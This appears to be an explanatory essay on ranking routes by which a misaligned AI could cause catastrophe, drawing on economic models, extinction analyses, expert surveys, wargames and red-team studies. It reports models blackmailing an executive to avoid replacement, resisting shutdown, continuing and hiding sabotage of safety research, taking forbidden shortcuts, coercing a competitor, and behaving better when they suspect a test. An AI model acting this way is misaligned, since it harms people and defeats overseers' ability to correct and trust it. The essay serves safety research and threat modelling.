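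Peace may also come on bad terms for humans. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, war destroys a fifth of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. War is therefore worth 40% of the total to each side, and the fifth that war would have destroyed leaves room for a deal. If the AI side instead had a 95% chance of winning, war would be worth 76% to it and 4% to humans, so humans would do better to accept a deal that gave them 5%.

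*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models an AI system that doesn't care about people and gives them resources only to keep them useful or to avoid harm they could do to it. If people could do it no harm and it could produce 90% as much without them, it would give up at most 10% of the resources to keep their help. If people needed 20% to live as well as they did before AI, the system would accept no deal that left them that well off. Mohseni gives the example of American horses and mules, whose numbers fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

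Barnett answers that an AI system that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees if the system can get everything it wants without using anything people have. But a system with open-ended goals would want their land and energy, and it could outbid people for them without using violence. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade would fail with an AI so powerful that it would lose nothing by fighting and people had nothing to offer it. They expect this point to come late, because even a system that is better at everything gains by leaving its least valuable work to humans. Mohseni replies that this work must also be worth more than the resources people need to live on.

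Trade therefore seems a decent reason to rank violent routes low for a system that still needs people and expects to last a long time, but a weak one if either condition fails. Mohseni recommends tracking how much of what AI systems need still depends on human work, as well as how capable the systems are. Planners should also keep lawful routes on the list, because a system could slowly buy up everything people need without breaking any rule that a monitor enforces.

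### Putting prices on the stages of an attack

Most of these terms are guesses, but people can measure some costs. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind do this for cyberattacks by people who use AI. Their main worry is that AI could make the expensive stages of an attack cheap. They choose a "basket" of typical attacks and track how AI changes the cost of each stage, which they compare to measuring inflation.

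Ten offensive security experts at Google estimated how much labour and money an average colleague would need to repeat each stage of thirteen major attacks since 2010 without AI. A stage counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total cost. Preparing the attack tools was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks and averaged about 36% of the cost. Researching the target was a bottleneck in seven and averaged about 19%, while installing the tools averaged only about 3%. An AI system that made tool preparation free would therefore cut the cost of an attack by more than a third on average, far more than one that made installation free.

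These cost estimates are rough and come from very few cases. The final stage, in which attackers carry out their objective, cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 without the 2020 SolarWinds attack. Still, planners who use the method have to specify which stage they think AI will make cheaper, and by how much. Rodriguez and colleagues also expect attackers to adapt as prices change, so they plan to keep updating the basket.

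The framework estimates only the cost term, *c*, so a planner who looked only for expensive stages could miss a cheap one that is the most likely to get an attacker caught. The estimates are also for human attackers, and a planner would have to redo them for every stage before using the framework to predict what a misaligned system would do.

### How far the comparison with human attackers holds

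Security researchers have tested a "work-averse" model of attackers because planners need evidence about how much even human attackers dislike effort. An AI system could differ from human attackers in its aversion to effort and in every other term of the economic calculation.

For an AI system, the closest equivalents to prison are shutdown, retraining and loss of access, which matter only if it cares about something beyond its current task. If it doesn't, *L* is close to zero. In the worked case, setting *L* to 0 makes route A worth +28 and route B worth +40, or +10 with the defence on B. The defence that previously deterred the system now diverts it to route A. So a defence that relies on the system fearing failure may do little if the system has short-sighted goals, while physically blocking the route would still work.

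People can also run many copies of an AI system. If ten copies each tried route A, and their chances were independent, at least one would succeed 97% of the time. But their chances probably wouldn't be independent, because the copies share the same blind spots and a defender who catches one will look for the others. Running copies also changes the penalty, because a system that cares only about the goal it shares with its copies may lose little if people shut down one copy but a great deal if they shut down all of them. Salib and Goldstein suggest treating copies as a single player if they have identical goals and can coordinate. Copies that can't communicate may still make the same choice because they reason alike.

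Finally, an AI system may misjudge its odds. If the system in the worked case believed that route A would work half the time, it would value A at +23 and choose it over B, although A actually works only 30% of the time. A planner therefore needs to estimate both the *p* the system believes, to predict which route it will attempt, and the actual *p*, to predict whether the attempt will succeed.

This also means that a defence deters a system only if the system knows about it, though a hidden alarm may still catch an attempt. Overconfident systems would probably make failed attempts on easy routes. Those failures would be a useful warning, but a misleading guide to what a better-calibrated system would do.

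### Predicting success without predicting the method

The best argument against all these calculations is that a more capable agent may use options its modelers can't list. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can confidently predict who will win, but not which moves the grandmaster will make. Anyone who could reliably predict those moves could play just as well. Similarly, people might reasonably expect that a much more capable system will achieve its goals, yet have no idea how. Arbital's entry supports part of this argument, because its examples depend on programmers failing to foresee the next plan in a world with too many possibilities to search completely.

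An incomplete list of routes affects some conclusions more than others. If a planner finds a listed route that beats doing nothing, the conclusion that the system will try something can still hold. An unlisted route could change which route the system takes, but it can't make doing nothing the best option. If every listed route is worse than doing nothing, as in the worked case after the defence, a single missing route could overturn the conclusion that the system will stay put.

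How much this matters depends on the gap in capability between the system and its modelers, and on what people have given the system access to. A system that can edit only a few files has far fewer options than one that can use the internet, hire people and spend money. A system about as capable as its modelers may consider similar plans to theirs. Ranking pathways by cost is most useful for limited systems like these. Carlsmith thinks the incentives of these earlier, weaker systems matter a lot, because people could use the systems' work to make later ones safer.

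For much more capable systems, Yudkowsky's entry recommends allowing only strategies that people have actively approved, instead of allowing everything except a list of forbidden ones. A developer can do this without guessing which forbidden strategy the system would choose. But it limits what the system can do for its users, and people still have to recognise which strategies are safe to approve. The restriction also has to work on a system that may be better than people at finding gaps in the rules.

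## What experts conclude from analysis, surveys and role-play

Nobody has measured most of the quantities needed to compare how hard each route to catastrophe would be for a misaligned AI system, so planners often ask experts to judge the routes directly. Some experts start from a catastrophe and work backward to what it would require. Others answer surveys or role-play a crisis to see which routes come up.

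### Working back from extinction

For *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team worked backwards from human extinction, examining in turn whether an AI system could use nuclear war, pathogens or climate change to kill everyone. They did not consider whether any system would try.

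Vermeer's team judged nuclear war a poor route to extinction. Even if a system launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, they expected some people to survive, because humans are too numerous and too spread out. They found pathogens a plausible route, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the system would have to reach them somehow. Ordinary global warming wouldn't be enough, since people could move towards the poles. A system that secretly organised the mass production of much stronger greenhouse gases could leave them nowhere to go, though Vermeer thinks this, like the other routes, would be extremely hard to do.

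This ranking depends heavily on the requirement that everyone dies. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A planner trying to prevent the first billion deaths would have no reason to rank nuclear war last.

The team also concluded that a system would need four things to succeed:

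- the aim of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to carry on without people once society had begun to collapse.

Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps without meaning to. The first requirement, a deliberate aim, is the most doubtful. In some published scenarios, AI systems run whole industries and gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need, without aiming to kill anyone. RAND's team chose three dangers that all call for a deliberate campaign, so it isn't surprising that they found a deliberate aim necessary.

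Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that the RAND study concentrates on the easy part, which is killing everyone once people have permanently lost control. A system could then order some people to kill the others, and could take as long as it needed. On this view, the hard step is taking control, and the choice between pathogens and greenhouse gases hardly matters.

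If the Observatory is right, a planner should spend very little on the last step of each route and a lot on the steps before it. But the objection affects some of RAND's three findings more than others. Unlimited time would help a system find isolated survivors of a pandemic, but control over every government would not by itself make the existing warheads more destructive.

### How "and" and "or" change a ranking

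RAND's four requirements form what engineers call an "and" gate, because the attempt fails if any one of them is missing. An "or" gate needs only one of its inputs. Engineers use both in fault trees, diagrams that put an accident at the top and trace its possible causes downwards. The risk analysts Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum published a fault-tree model of catastrophe from superintelligence in 2017. They took its structure from the existing literature, so the model probably omits any route that the literature had missed.

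The choice of gate can reverse a ranking. Suppose that route A needs three things, each with a 50% chance, and route B needs two, each with a 40% chance. If the chances are independent, A succeeds 12.5% of the time and B 16%, so B ranks first. Then someone notices that one of A's requirements, help from a person, can come about in three ways:

```
Route A succeeds
└── AND
    ├── nobody notices in time (50%)
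    ├── the system has enough money (50%)
    └── somebody helps: OR
        ├── a person it deceives (50%)
        ├── a person it pays (50%)
        └── a person who shares its aims (50%)
```

The chance that all three kinds of helper fail to appear is 12.5%, so the chance of finding at least one is 87.5%. Route A's estimated chance of success is now about 22%, which ranks it above B, but only because the planner has thought harder about route A.

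The tree also helps developers choose a defence. If a developer stopped the system from paying anyone, A's chance of success would fall only from 22% to 19%, because two kinds of helper would remain. If the developer were certain to notice in time, the chance would fall to zero.

All of this assumes that the inputs are independent, and for AI systems they often won't be. A system that can persuade thousands of people to keep a secret is probably also good at getting hold of a chemical plant. If a system's general ability decided everything, each route's requirements would all be met or all be missed together. In the original version of the two routes, without the extra helpers, Route A would then succeed 50% of the time and Route B 40%, which puts A first again. Multiplying the probabilities of RAND's four requirements as though they were independent could therefore make extinction look much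 less likely than it is.

Even so, writing out a tree protects against the common mistake of judging a whole story more likely than one of its steps. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Forecasters who read about a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a break in relations gave a higher probability than those who read only about the break. The combination can't be more likely, since every case of both is also a case of the break, but the invasion made the break easier to believe by supplying a reason for it. Accounts of AI takeover are full of such reasons, so a planner who has just read a persuasive account should check that they haven't given it a higher probability than its least likely step.

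Some pathway models are qualitative. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, says that people mostly discuss such risks in vague terms, and traces six of them, including sudden and gradual loss of control, step by step from a hazard through an event to its consequences. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with dangerous knowledge, the event is the release of a biological agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. This helps a planner see where a defence could break the chain, but it doesn't rank the pathways, and Chin doesn't claim that it does.

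A fault tree can also miss accidents in which no component fails. Suppose an AI tool correctly summarises a power station's alarms and an operator acts correctly on each summary, but the summaries arrive ten minutes too late. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* recommends a different method for such cases, which safety engineers already use in other industries. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, map who controls what and what information each controller gets back, and then look for actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances. The method is good at finding pathways that a list of faults would leave out, but analysts still need another way to decide which pathway is most likely.

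### Asking experts to weigh scenarios

Journalists often report an expert's "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The views reported in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) vary widely. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, considers any figure a wild guess and the event much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some people mean extinction by "doom" and others mean the loss of human control over society. Even if everyone agreed on a number, it wouldn't help rank the pathways to catastrophe, because it covers all of them.

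Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked a more useful question. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The researchers had to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and say how likely it was that each of these scenarios had been responsible:

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
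| Superintelligence | A single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world |
| Influence-seeking systems | Training accidentally produces many systems that seek influence, and people permanently lose theirs |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AI systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people lose some influence for good |
| War | Developments in AI lead to a catastrophic war between humans |
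| Misuse | People cause the catastrophe by deliberately misusing AI |

The median answers for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%. "Other scenarios" had the highest median, 20%. Respondents described some of these in comments. Most had no public write-up, although a few were variations on the scenarios in the table.

Individual researchers held much stronger views than the medians suggest. Nearly two-thirds gave 10% or less to at least three of the scenarios, and every scenario had at least one researcher who gave it 70% or more. If one expert gives two scenarios 90% and 10%, and another gives them 10% and 90%, the average is an even split that neither of them believes. A planner who spread money evenly across the five scenarios because of the medians would be mistaking disagreement among experts for evidence that the scenarios are equally likely.

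The respondents also had little confidence in their own estimates, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die). They gave this rating even though Clarke and colleagues had told them to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. The scenarios could also overlap, and Clarke and colleagues advise treating the results only as an indication of what researchers find plausible.

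The survey is also hard to use for ranking pathways, because its first three scenarios, which concern misaligned systems, don't settle what the systems do. The median respondent gave these scenarios a combined 50%, but they mainly describe how many systems there are and what they want. Two researchers could both put 40% on the superintelligence scenario while one expected a cyberattack and the other a campaign of persuasion. The five scenarios also came from a few well-known writings, including Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and an essay by Christiano that supplied two of the scenarios. Most respondents worked at organisations where people would have read and discussed these writings.

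*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a later survey of a much larger panel on a wider range of risks. In three rounds between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part in a Delphi study, in which people answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Of 24 risks, the experts assessed those in which they had some expertise, dividing 100 points for each among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments add no new precautions against AI risks, and once assuming that they take practical, cost-effective ones.

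The table gives the average chance of catastrophe for five of the risks. The first figure for misalignment is approximate.

| Risk | No new precautions | Practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

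The experts' ranking of risks depended on the question. When they could pick any three risks as their greatest concerns, they chose weapons and cyberattacks most often (27%), and dangerous capabilities fell below the centralisation of power and disinformation. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth among their concerns but twentieth by average severity. Assuming practical precautions, they gave environmental harm a 12% chance of catastrophe, higher than for misalignment.

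The broad definition of a catastrophe makes that last comparison less surprising. It includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. An expert who gave environmental harm 12% may have been thinking of large financial losses, while one who gave misalignment 9% may have been thinking of human extinction. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have pictured different kinds of harm. Any of RAND's three routes could meet the definition while falling far short of extinction.

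The categories also don't match the pathways a threat modeler would want to compare. The definition of "dangerous capabilities" includes mass harm by misaligned systems, so a system that deceived its developers and then attacked a power grid could be counted under that category or under misalignment. Competition between developers makes several pathways more likely by encouraging companies to release unsafe systems, but it isn't itself a pathway, so ranking it against weapons repeats the mistake of comparing an early step with a complete pathway.

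A large panel may contain much less evidence than its size suggests. If the experts have read the same books and talk to the same colleagues, their errors will tend to go in the same direction. Suppose that the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *r*. An average over *n* experts is then about as reliable as an average over this many independent ones:

**n / (1 + (n − 1)r)**

At most 163 experts rated any one risk. If the correlation between their errors were 0.3, their average would be about as reliable as that of three independent experts, and adding another thousand experts would barely improve it. Nobody knows the real correlation for this panel. The published margins of error, such as 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities, reflect how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but they don't account for errors that such experts share.

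The Delphi method's anonymity makes it harder for famous participants to sway the rest, and a second round lets people correct a misunderstanding of the question. But by the third round everyone has read the same arguments, so agreement then is weaker evidence than agreement among people who had never discussed the question. The experts in this study still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment.

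Their numbers may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues report that specialists in a danger often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. People who are worried about AI may also be more willing to fill in a long survey about it. The ranking would still hold if every estimate were too high by the same proportion, but not if specialists in misalignment overestimated more than specialists in fraud. The study can't rule that out because each expert rated only their own fields.

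### Playing out a crisis

In role-play exercises, unlike in surveys, participants have to decide what to do next and then deal with an opponent's response. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of one such game, Intelligence Rising, between September 2020 and July 2024.

Four teams usually play, two as governments (the United States and China) and two as technology companies. Each turn, a team decides which AI research to fund and takes up to two other actions of its own invention, which it can keep secret. A facilitator decides the results. The players came from think tanks, university courses, AI companies, insurers and elsewhere, most often in groups of 8 to 12. At least 39 of the 43 sessions included someone working in, or training for, AI development or governance.

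Teams spied on each other constantly, and stealing a rival's AI model or research secrets was one of the most common events. Companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often neglected it in private. Several teams tended to reach the most advanced AI at about the same time, and a government that was losing the race often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. People choose every step in these pathways to catastrophe, though some of the pathways could make the release of a misaligned system more likely.

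Under the rules of the role-play game, no team plays the AI, so a misaligned system cannot choose a pathway to catastrophe. When a team finishes building its most advanced system, a dice roll usually determines whether the system is safe, and if any team's system is unsafe, the story ends badly. The 43 sessions therefore provide no evidence about whether a misaligned system would prefer cyberattack to persuasion.

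The dice also act as an "or" gate, because one unsafe system is enough for a bad ending. If each system has a 30% chance of being unsafe, the chance of a bad ending is 30% when one team builds a system and 66% when three teams do. Races between many developers will therefore look very dangerous in the game. They may well be dangerous in reality, but the 66% figure assumes that the three systems fail independently. If all three developers used the same safety method, their systems might mostly be safe or unsafe together, and the extra teams would add much less risk.

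Other patterns also follow partly from the design. Each team has a score for "cyber power" and can act in secret, so some spying is to be expected. Early versions of the game had other kinds of team, but the designers found that teams that neither did advanced AI research nor had power over the companies doing it had little effect on the outcome. Leaving those teams out makes the game manageable, but it also means there is no team to take or resist a route through, say, a small country's hospitals or a trade union.

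A designer could instead have a player control the AI system. The player would then choose the route during the game, and an imaginative player might think of one that nobody had listed. But the player would still have a person's sense of what is difficult or frightening, and would be trying to win before the session ends. If most players chose to bribe an official, this might only show that bribery is easy to describe to a facilitator. An AI system that could run a thousand copies of itself and wait ten years might do something quite different.

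Gruetzemacher and colleagues disclose that their findings come from the memories of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and wrote the paper, and who had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 sessions. The facilitators also report that running the games made them significantly more worried about a direct military conflict over AI. They may have learned something about how governments behave under pressure, but spending almost 200 hours watching people act out such crises, under rules the facilitators had written, would probably make a conflict feel likelier whether or not it was. The games are more convincing as a way to find routes to catastrophe than as a way to rank them. If a team thinks of a new way to steal a model, the idea deserves a look even if the rest of the session was unrealistic.

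### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

Experts on AI catastrophe don't get the kind of feedback that weather forecasters get, who find out the next day whether it rained. After a few hundred weather forecasts, anyone can check whether it rained on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance. Experts who forecast AI-enabled biological attacks on a similar scale also lack this feedback. The survey by Clarke and colleagues is an extreme case, because its question assumes that an existential catastrophe has already happened. The answers could be scored only if one did happen, and it might leave no survivors.

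The Delphi panel's estimates run to late 2030, but the outcome by then may not show whether they were right. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without new precautions, and the other six at least 5%. At those minimums, the chance of no catastrophe in the period would be 11% if the risks were independent, but could be as high as 90% if they tended to occur together. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be strong evidence against the estimates if the risks were independent, but could be very weak evidence if they were linked. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask the experts which assumption was right. The estimates would also no longer apply if governments had taken new precautions in the meantime.

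Planners could learn sooner whose judgment to trust by asking experts to predict earlier steps. Before a developer tests a new model, each expert could write down which forbidden action it will attempt most often when someone threatens to replace it. The results would arrive within weeks, and a dozen such tests would make it fairly clear whose judgment deserved more weight. Saeri and colleagues also suggest adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together on the dispute. Someone who expected sabotaged research and someone who expected theft could agree in advance on what evidence would change each person's mind. Skill at predicting a model's first harmful act might not carry over to predicting a catastrophe, but consistently getting the first act wrong would be a good reason to doubt an expert's predictions about catastrophe.

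## What red-team experiments on models show

Researchers can check some predictions about misaligned systems by observing today's models in staged situations. In red-team elicitation, they construct these situations, with prompting or training, to bring out the worst behaviour that a model can or will produce. When threat modelers rank pathways, the results mainly help them estimate how likely a system would be to attempt each one.

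### How researchers build an experiment

Most of these experiments have the same five parts:

1. **A goal.** Researchers give the model a job, such as managing a company's email.
2. **A conflict.** Something threatens the goal or the model itself, such as a plan to replace it.
3. **A set of affordances.** The model can use certain tools, such as reading and sending messages.
4. **An opportunity to misbehave.** Some harmful use of those tools would resolve the conflict.
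5. **A count.** Researchers run the scenario many times and record how often the model takes the opportunity.

The count measures propensity only if the instructions leave the model free to choose. If researchers order a model to answer questions wrongly and it does, they learn that it can underperform on purpose, but not that it tends to. Developers also test how well models can carry out sabotage without a monitor noticing, which measures capability.

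### Blackmail at a fictional company

Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). In their best-known scenario, the model handles email for a fictional company and has the goal of making American industry more competitive. It learns from the emails that an executive who is having an affair plans to replace it that afternoon. It can threaten to reveal the affair unless the executive cancels the plan.

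In 100 runs each, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive 96 times, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80 times, and DeepSeek-R1 79 times. When the researchers removed both the replacement and the conflict over goals, the models almost never misbehaved. For some models, either pressure alone was enough to cause misbehavior. Telling the models not to use personal information as leverage lowered the rates but didn't bring them to zero. In two other scenarios, the possible harmful acts were leaking confidential documents and cancelling an emergency alert for an executive trapped in a server room.

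The researchers also told Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test or in real use. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. This makes it harder to dismiss the blackmail as play-acting by a model that had recognized the test. But the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so whatever made the model more likely to call a run real may also have made it more likely to choose blackmail.

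Rates of harmful action differ greatly between models. *TrustMI* (2026) re-ran the blackmail scenario on six models that anyone can download. When the models were threatened with replacement and the paper's own adjustment to them was set to zero, the larger of two Qwen 3.5 models took the harmful action in 76% of runs and the smaller one in 4%. The other four never did, although the margin of error on each zero reaches 13%. Depending on which of these models a planner had tested, they might put blackmail near the top of a ranking or leave it out.

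### Resistance to shutdown

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, at Palisade Research, used a simpler set-up in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave 13 models simple maths problems, which the models fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, a notice warned that the next use of the command would shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. Several models interfered with the shutdown script, up to 97% of the time in some conditions, and some did so despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown.

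The rates depended heavily on the wording. In 2025, Rajamanoharan and Nanda traced much of the same behaviour to ambiguity, because the models had instructions both to finish the problems and to let the shutdown happen. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

That paper also separates a modest claim from a much stronger one. The experiment supports the modest claim that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations. But the model only kept working on math problems, which is little evidence about whether some future systems will resist even when this would lead to an existential catastrophe.

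### Sabotage of safety research

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has focused on an intermediate pathway in which a model working as a research assistant sabotages safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) varies four features of its scenarios: the purpose of the research, the method, whether the research would change the model under test or a different one, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. A second AI model played the user and simulated the results of the first model's commands.

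These red-team experiments found no confirmed sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but people checked a sample of them and judged every case in it to be a false alarm.

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a larger round of tests in 2026 that put four newer Claude models through 297 scenarios. Again, no model began to sabotage the research unprompted. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the true rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a model that did a million similar tasks would attempt sabotage about ten thousand times.

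The institute also ran a continuation test. A separate model wrote a realistic record of an assistant sabotaging its work, and the testers cut the record off partway. The model under test then took over as though the earlier work were its own. It could report the damage, repair it or continue the sabotage.

| Model | Actively continued the sabotage | Share of those cases in which its output hid what its reasoning showed |
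|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | no cases |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview adds that an earlier version of the model continued the sabotage in 12% of cases.

In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) take the disguised continuations as a sign of scheming, or covertly pursuing aims that the developer would reject. UK AISI says it does not know what causes them. That caution seems right, because the model never began sabotage itself, and language models tend to continue in the style of the text they receive. The result still matters to a developer that runs many models together, since one model could take over work that another has corrupted.

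A continuation test can't show which route a model would choose, because the record has already chosen one.

### The single-exit problem

The blackmail study has a similar limitation. Uuk and colleagues observe that its scenarios made the harmful act the only option that preserved the model's goal. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) add in *Lessons from a Chimp* that the researchers acknowledged this in the study's supplementary material. Such a scenario measures whether a model will take a harmful option, not whether it would prefer that option to another that also preserved its goal.

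In terms of attacker economics, the result suggests that blackmail was worth more to the model than doing nothing, but it doesn't show that blackmail was worth more than falsifying a report, persuading a different manager or any other route the researchers left out.

The blackmail rate in a single-exit test, where the model has only one route to its goal, is therefore roughly an upper limit on how often the model would choose blackmail if it had other routes. Adding a second route would normally lower the rate and might bring it close to zero. A low rate is more useful for ranking, because a model that refuses its only route is unlikely to choose that route when it has alternatives. Single-exit tests are better evidence for moving a route down a ranking than for moving one up, provided that the model did not refuse merely because it recognised a test.

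Threat modelers can't tell which of two acts a model prefers by comparing rates from separate scenarios. For example, a model might blackmail someone in 80% of runs of one scenario and leak documents in 40% of runs of another simply because the blackmail scenario had a closer deadline or a clearer hint. Researchers have to offer both acts in the same situation to learn which one the model prefers.

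### What a test of preference needs

To test which route a model prefers, researchers need to offer it several routes of known difficulty, along with an honest alternative and incentives they can vary. For example, a model could avoid replacement by falsifying a test result, pressuring an employee or openly asking for a review. To measure the difficulty of each route, researchers would first order the model to take it and count how often the model succeeded. They would then let the model choose freely, and repeat the experiment with different difficulties, rewards and penalties.

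The changes matter because different motives can produce the same choice. The figures in this made-up example are the share of runs in which each model falsifies the result.

| | Falsifying is easier | Pressure is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 70% | 15% |
| Model Y | 70% | 68% |

If the researchers had tested only the situation in the left-hand column, the two models would have looked identical. Model X mostly takes whichever route is easier, so a developer who made falsification harder should expect it to switch. Model Y mostly sticks to falsification, perhaps because training made it averse to threatening people. Least-effort reasoning would therefore predict Model X's behaviour well but Model Y's badly.

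No published experiment seems to have all these features. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) comes closest. It tested ten models on seven realistic office tasks, each with an official procedure and one shortcut. In one task, a cloud service is about to slow down because its budget has run short. The model can reduce its use of the service and ask for an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval.

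Each task came in eight versions, and each model tried every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The table shows six of the versions.

| Version | Shortcuts taken in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, but with critical stakes | 4 |
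| Rules on the shortcut are vague | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The results partly support the argument that models choose a route by weighing its benefits against its drawbacks. Models rarely took a shortcut that gained them nothing, and they took a forbidden one about nine times as often when the official route was blocked. In most cases the researchers could confirm from transcripts, the model had tried the official route first. Telling a model that the task was critical made no difference, which suggests that planners should pay more attention to which routes are open than to how urgent a situation sounds.

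But even with the official route blocked, the models took no shortcut in 173 of the 210 runs. In the budget task, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, whereas GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. So closing one route does not always lead a model to take the next, contrary to the simplest version of least-effort reasoning. Each task had only one shortcut, so the experiment can't show which of several harmful routes a model would choose. The stakes were also deliberately low.

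Other studies have some of the missing features. *SchemeArena* (2026) separates propensity from capability by recording whether a model schemes voluntarily and whether it succeeds when given guidance. Researchers could use the same approach to measure how difficult each route is. The models in that experiment, such as o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old.

In the AISI scenarios, a model that objected to a piece of research had a limited choice: it could openly refuse to do the work or secretly do it badly. Souly and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 and the early version of Opus 4.5 often refused but did not sabotage the work. The models sometimes explained that they thought a model's self-preservation was worth protecting. This is mild evidence that they preferred open refusal to sabotage, at least when refusing carried little penalty.

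An open-ended simulation can also reveal routes that nobody listed. Anthropic describes a test by Andon Labs in which AI agents ran competing vending-machine businesses and were warned that only the most profitable would stay in operation. An early version of Mythos Preview made a competitor dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to cut them off to dictate the competitor's prices. The model found this route itself, though it could have competed through ordinary sales. But nobody had measured how hard the alternatives were, so the test can't show whether the model favoured coercion or just found it easy.

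### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably in a test, can make the model look safer than it is. If a model behaved like Claude Opus 4 in the blackmail study and called half of its runs a test, it would blackmail someone in about 31% of all runs. If its successor behaved the same way but called 90% of its runs a test, the rate would fall to about 11%, and the successor would look much safer only because it was better at recognising tests.

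Evaluation awareness can also make a model look more dangerous. A model that thinks a situation is fictional may play the part the plot seems to call for, or may do something harmful because it thinks no real person could get hurt. But believing that the target is real does not always restrain a model. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that in replays of a July 2026 test that had reached real targets, three Claude models attacked even when they said, when asked, that the person was real.

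Researchers can't rely on a model's text to show whether it suspects it is being tested. In one set of tests, Anthropic used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into short descriptions, and found signs of evaluation awareness in 7.6% of Mythos Preview's turns. In most of those turns, the model's text didn't mention it. When the researchers suppressed the related internal patterns in an earlier version, the model became more willing to help with harmful requests, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. This suggests that awareness was hiding some misbehaviour in those tests, but not much of the kind that matters most for loss of control.

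More realistic simulations only partly prevent models from recognizing tests. Souly and colleagues distinguish awareness that comes from an unrealistic environment from awareness that comes from the task itself. They improved their simulator until the best of three models could tell simulated ordinary coding sessions from real ones only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios, often because the stakes were unusually high. Even a realistic test of a dramatic situation may be recognizable because such situations are rare.

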